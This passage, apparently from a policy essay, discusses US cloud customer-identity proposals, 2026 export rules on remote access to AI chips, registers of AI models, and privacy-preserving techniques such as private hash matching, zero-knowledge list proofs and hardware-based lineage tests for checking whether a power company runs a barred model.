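The Department first asked for views on identity checks in 2021, before the training reports were part of the plan, and received 21 comments. Most commenters expected the checks to burden providers, and some doubted the checks would work, because experienced hackers know how to avoid them. Others feared the Department's accompanying power to block customers from particular countries would drive business to foreign providers. Several asked the Department to respect European and Californian privacy law.

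The Department responded by letting each provider design its own checks according to its risks. It estimated that the rule would affect between 25 and 1,837 companies. The higher figure includes every telecommunications reseller in the United States, most of which probably do not rent out computing.

Customer checks can be tiresome for honest users such as students, and it is reasonable to doubt their effectiveness because a hacker with a stolen passport and card may pass them. But a false identity costs money and leaves traces, and investigators can connect two accounts that use the same false name.

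The civil-liberties objection is that identity checks could endanger people who have good reasons to stay anonymous. The Department's definition of a cloud service included free trials and proxy services, which hide a user's internet address from the sites they visit. An exiled journalist who ran a website on an American server would have had to prove her identity to the provider. Her safety would then have depended on how well the provider protected her records and on which governments could persuade the American police to request them.

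A provider could apply for an exemption if it ran an approved programme to detect abuse. The programme had to look for warning signs such as "suspicious or anomalous activity" in an account, and the Department would count voluntary help to law enforcement in the provider's favour. The exemption would replace one intrusion with another, because an exempt provider would know less about its customers' identities but have to watch their behaviour more closely.

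### What replaced it

In March 2025, *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in the AGORA database of AI policy, still described the proposal as not enacted, and the Department does not appear to have completed it since. In January 2025, Trump revoked Biden's order, which was the basis for the training reports and foreign resellers' duties. He left his own 2021 order in place, so the Department could still revive the identity checks.

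Instead, the government has attached customer checks to its controls on chips. Under the January 2026 rule on chips for China, published in the Federal Register, the recipient must use "rigorous Know Your Customer (KYC) procedures" to keep unauthorised parties from using the chips remotely. The November rule on data centres that rent computing to Chinese companies goes further. *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), from the Bureau of Industry and Security, says the rule is meant to stop companies from getting round chip restrictions by renting machines in third countries.

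Suppliers of chips and servers must now ask whether a foreign data centre's customers include companies from China or other restricted countries, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026). Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains that the rule also extends beyond the direct customer to a firm that rents computing to train or supply models for a restricted company. If a data centre refuses to answer, its supplier is presumed to know of a violation, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), whereas Jones Day describes the refusal as a warning sign that the supplier has to resolve.

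These questions concern companies' headquarters and parent companies, so a data centre can answer most of them from company registers without asking anyone for a passport. But the answers go to a commercial supplier, so Nvidia, for example, could learn which companies rent from each of its customers. An independent auditor could read the customer list instead and give the supplier only a yes or no.

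The rule may still change. The bureau is accepting comments until 19 January 2027, according to Morrison Foerster. WilmerHale questions the rule's legal basis because the bureau used to advise that renting out computing power was outside its export rules.

Congress has considered less demanding approaches. The Cloud Security Act, which two House members introduced in June, would let providers voluntarily report suspected misuse to the Commerce Department, according to *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026). It would not require new records on ordinary customers, but each provider would decide what looked suspicious. Three bills on chip exports were closer to passing in December. *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* (Eastland) reports that congressional leaders had agreed to attach them to the annual defence bill. Senator Elizabeth Warren, who supports the bills,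 wants every exported chip tagged to show which country it is in, though such a tag would not show who uses the chip or which model it runs.

### A government register of models

A government could also record the models themselves. In 2023 the legal scholars Gillian Hadfield and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and the technology publisher Tim O'Reilly proposed that developers disclose basic facts about large AI models to a national registry. The European Union has since adopted something similar for the largest models. A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks after a model's training passes 10²⁵ operations, and the Commission publishes a list of the models it considers to pose systemic risks. China requires companies to file details of many generative AI services before offering them to the public.

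With a register, officials would know when a new developer had reached the frontier and whom to call about a dangerous flaw. If entries listed each model's hash and base model, officials could also warn everyone who had registered a derivative of the faulty model. A dated entry could help settle a dispute over which of two related models came first.

But a register lists only developers who comply, and a thief or a hostile state will not. It would also be very large if it covered derivative models. At ten minutes each, the owners of Hugging Face's 2.9 million model repositories would need more than 480,000 hours to register them. Students and hobbyists would have to do much of that work, and many would probably stop publishing instead. A duty to register can also become a need for permission if officials gain the power to refuse or delete an entry.

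A high threshold removes most of this burden, but it also removes most of the register's value for tracing lineage, because the models that run in hospitals and factories are often small derivatives that would fall below it. A short register of the largest models is still a reasonable way to find out who is building them, but a bill of materials supplied at the point of sale is better for tracing the derivatives inside products.

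### Five tests for excessive surveillance

People often call such schemes excessive without saying what would make them acceptable. Five questions make the complaint testable:

- Whose data does the scheme collect, and did those people make or sell the model, or only use it?
- How much does it collect, and could officials answer their question with less?
- How long does the holder keep the data, and does a fixed date force deletion?
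- Who can see it, and does anyone record each time they do?
- What else could someone do with it, whatever the rules say today?

A scheme is excessive if another scheme would answer the same security question while doing better on at least one of these tests and no worse on the others. Under this definition, collecting a lot of data can be justified only if no narrower method would work.

| Method | Whose data | How much | Kept for | Open to | Possible other uses |
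|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signature in a public log | The signer | Login identity and a hash | Permanently | Everyone | Unmasking a pseudonymous developer |
| Bill of materials | Makers and suppliers | Names of models, data and software | As long as the buyer chooses | The buyer and whoever it shows | Finding weak points to attack; copying a rival |
| Lineage test | The model's developer | A score; the weights too, in a white-box test | Only the result needs keeping | The investigator | Stealing the weights, if the laboratory is careless |
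| Provider's logs | Every customer | Often full questions and answers | As long as the provider or a court decides | The provider; police and litigants with an order | Almost anything |
| Customer checks, 2024 proposal | Every customer | Identity, payment and internet addresses | Verification records: two years after closure or last use | Staff who need it; police | Tracing a person's other activity online |
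| Register of large models | Developers | Facts about training; perhaps hashes and ancestry | Probably permanently | Officials, and perhaps the public | Deciding who may publish |

A public signature passes these tests for a company that wants buyers to know its name. Requiring one from a pseudonymous hobbyist would be excessive, because an ordinary key would be enough.

Once a provider had established that an account belonged only to Americans, the 2024 proposal should have required it to delete the details it had collected for that check, since it had no further use for them under the rule. The Department could easily have added this requirement, but it only asked for comments on the idea.

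### Twenty million conversations

The last test is what someone could do with the data "whatever the rules say today", because rules about how data may be used do not always hold. In January 2026 a federal judge in New York ordered OpenAI to give 20 million ChatGPT conversations to news organisations that were suing it for copyright infringement, according to the Atlantic Council. OpenAI had to remove identifying details, such as names, from the conversations. In May 2025, in the same litigation, the court had ordered OpenAI to keep conversations it would otherwise have deleted, a duty that lasted until September.

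Users typed these conversations to get answers, and OpenAI stored them to run its service. Neither expected a newspaper's lawyers to read them. The court had a legitimate reason to ask for them, since they could show whether ChatGPT reproduced the newspapers' articles, and it asked for only a sample. But removing names does not make a conversation anonymous if the user has described her job, her town and her illness. Even if just one conversation in a thousand contained such details, the lawyers would receive 20,000 of them.

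A cloud provider's customer records would be open to similar demands, and de-identifying them would defeat their purpose, which is to identify customers. The May order also shows that a court can override a promise to delete data after two years or thirty days, so reliable protection requires not collecting the data.

### Does a power company run a barred model?

Suppose a regulator has barred a model called Kestrel, and its derivatives, from systems that control the electricity supply. A power company uses ten models for tasks ranging from forecasting demand to summarising repair logs. The regulator only needs to know whether any of the ten is Kestrel or a derivative of it.

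The simplest method is a full inventory, in which the company lists every model, its supplier and the machines it runs on, and the regulator searches the list. But if 500 power companies do this, the regulator holds a guide to the software of the whole electricity network, which would be very valuable to a foreign intelligence service.

Sending only the models' hashes would hide very little. Anyone can download the public models, hash them and build a lookup table, so the hash of a public model reveals which model it is.

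### A private match

Two parties can compare lists of hashes without showing them to each other. Each party turns its hashes into numbers, disguises them with its own secret, and passes them to the other party, which disguises them again with its secret. The order of the disguises does not matter, so a hash on both lists ends up as the same number.

In one version, each party raises a number to a secret power and keeps the remainder after dividing by a fixed prime. With a prime of 23, a secret power of 3 for the company and 5 for the regulator, the calculation looks like this:

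| Model | Starting number | After its owner's disguise | After both disguises |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company's model | 4 | 18 | 3 |
| Kestrel, on the regulator's list | 4 | 12 | 3 |
| Another barred model | 6 | 2 | 8 |

The two 3s match, so the company is running a barred model. If the company shuffles the regulator's numbers before returning them, the regulator learns how many models match but not which ones. The company learns only how long the regulator's list is, so the regulator can keep the list's contents secret. A real system uses primes with hundreds of digits, or an equivalent method, so that nobody can work out the secret powers.

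This technique is mature. Google's and Microsoft's browsers use related methods to check users' passwords against lists of stolen ones. But a hash identifies only an exact file, so if the company fine-tunes Kestrel on its own repair logs, or changes a single weight to cheat, the check will miss it.

### A proof that a model is on an approved list

The regulator can instead require every model to be on an approved list, so that an altered copy of Kestrel fails the check rather than passing it. The company can prove that its model is on the list with a hash tree, which combines many hashes into a single root, as in Sigstore's public log. The regulator builds the tree from the hashes of all approved models and publishes the root.

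If the list has four models, A to D, a company that runs C can prove that C is on it with two other hashes, D's and the combined hash of A and B. Doubling the list adds one hash to the proof, so a list of a million models needs about 20, because 2²⁰ is 1,048,576. At 32 bytes each, 20 hashes take up 640 bytes.

This ordinary proof reveals that the model is C. A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Here the statement is "I know a hash, and 20 neighbouring hashes, that lead to the published root". The company's computer produces a short string of numbers that it would have only a negligible chance of producing if the statement were false. The regulator can check the string in a fraction of a second and learns nothing about which of the million models the company has.

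Proofs of this size are practical. The digital currency Zcash has used them since 2016 to show that a payment is valid without revealing who made it, and a modern computer produces one in seconds. It is harder to show that the hash belongs to the model the company runs, because the company could copy the hash of an approved model.

Proving in zero knowledge that a 15-gigabyte file has a given hash is slow. A common hash function processes 64 bytes at a time, so the file takes about 234 million rounds, and each round requires roughly 25,000 steps in the proof. At a million steps a second, the proof would take more than two months. A hash function designed for such proofs might reduce this to less than a day.

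Proving that an answer came from a particular model is also slow. zkLLM, a system that Haochen Sun and colleagues at the University of Waterloo published in 2024, took up to 15 minutes to prove a single run of a model with 13 billion weights. The 2025 zkGPT paper reports a time of less than 25 seconds for GPT-2, a small model from 2019. A power company could prove a few randomly chosen answers but not every answer, and a model the size of Kimi K2.5 would be far harder.

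The proof protects the company's secret, but the approved list behind it becomes a register of derivative models, which is another problem that faster computers will not solve. If the company fine-tunes an approved model on its repair logs, the new file isn't on the list, so the company has to register it. Everyone else who adapts a model for private use has to do the same.

### A lineage test that answers only yes or no

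To recognise a fine-tuned model, the regulator needs a test of the weights, which the company will not want to hand over. The test could run inside the kind of protected hardware that developers use to guard closed weights:

1. The regulator and the company agree on a test program and a threshold, and record the program's hash.
2. A protected machine loads the program and signs a report that this program, and no other, is running.
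3. The company and the regulator each send the machine an encrypted model, the company's own and Kestrel.
4. The program compares the weights, signs a yes or no, and erases both models.

The signed answer also has to identify the file that the machine tested, or the company could submit a harmless model and run another. The program can include a hash of the file mixed with a secret random number, so that nobody can look up the hash in a table. The machines in the company's control room then report the same value for the model they load.

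Yes-or-no answers limit what the regulator learns only if it asks few questions. Cisco's database for testing lineage contains about 150 base models. If the regulator ran the test against each one, the answers would usually reveal the company's base model. The program should therefore accept only barred models for comparison and keep a record of every question.

| Method | What the regulator learns | Unaltered Kestrel | Fine-tuned Kestrel | State in 2026 |
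|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full inventory | Every model and where it runs | Found, if listed | Found, if its parent is listed | Ready |
| Private match | The number of matches | Found | Missed | Mature for passwords |
| Approved-list proof | Whether the model is on the list | Rejected | Rejected, like all unregistered derivatives | List proofs are fast; proofs about large models are slow |
| Lineage test in protected hardware | Yes or no | Found | Usually found | The parts exist, but combining them would take new work |

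For the power company, the last method is the best of the four. It still has the faults of lineage tests, which can miss a heavily altered derivative and do not detect distillation. It also depends on the chip maker and on guards who keep attackers away from the machine. A zero-knowledge proof would remove the need to trust the hardware, but proofs for models of this size will probably remain too slow for some time.

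None of these methods shows that the company has declared all its models. An inspector still has to visit the control room and check that its machines run only what they report. If the company sends its questions to a model on someone else's server, the provider has to take the test instead.

### What narrow answers miss

The Bureau of Industry and Security argued in 2024 that hackers abandon a rented server soon after an attack, and that some resellers never record who their customers are. Fuller records would help because, as with the distillation campaigns, investigators can connect an attacker's accounts only if someone has kept comparable details about all of them for long enough.

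The same argument applies to models. Suppose five power companies buy repair software from five small suppliers, and all five products contain the same obscure derivative model with a hidden flaw. The model doesn't descend from Kestrel, so each company truthfully answers no when asked whether it uses a Kestrel descendant. A regulator could notice the shared model from the companies' full inventories, but not from their five signed answers.

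Critics reply that a register's scope always grows, and the history of the cloud proposal supports them. Trump's 2021 order was about hackers. By 2024 the plan also covered AI training, and the Department could have changed the definition of a reportable model through interpretive rules, which generally do not require public consultation. Lowering the threshold a thousandfold would have brought in academic projects. The government might then have held a foreign doctoral student's card number and login times because she used a grant for American computing time to run an experiment she planned to publish.

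Both sides have real concerns, but there is an option between a central database and no records. Each power company can keep its own full inventory and only answer the regulator's specific questions. If researchers later find a flaw in another model, the regulator can ask about that model. After an attack, the regulator could demand the full inventory with a judge's approval, for use only in that investigation. This is slower than searching a central database, perhaps by days, which could matter in an emergency.

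The companies could also use private matching among themselves. By comparing disguised hashes, they could learn, for example, that five of them run the same unapproved file, without revealing what else they use. An attacker could defeat this by giving each supplier a slightly different version of the model. The companies would then have to compare the model weights inside protected hardware, which takes far more computing than matching hashes.
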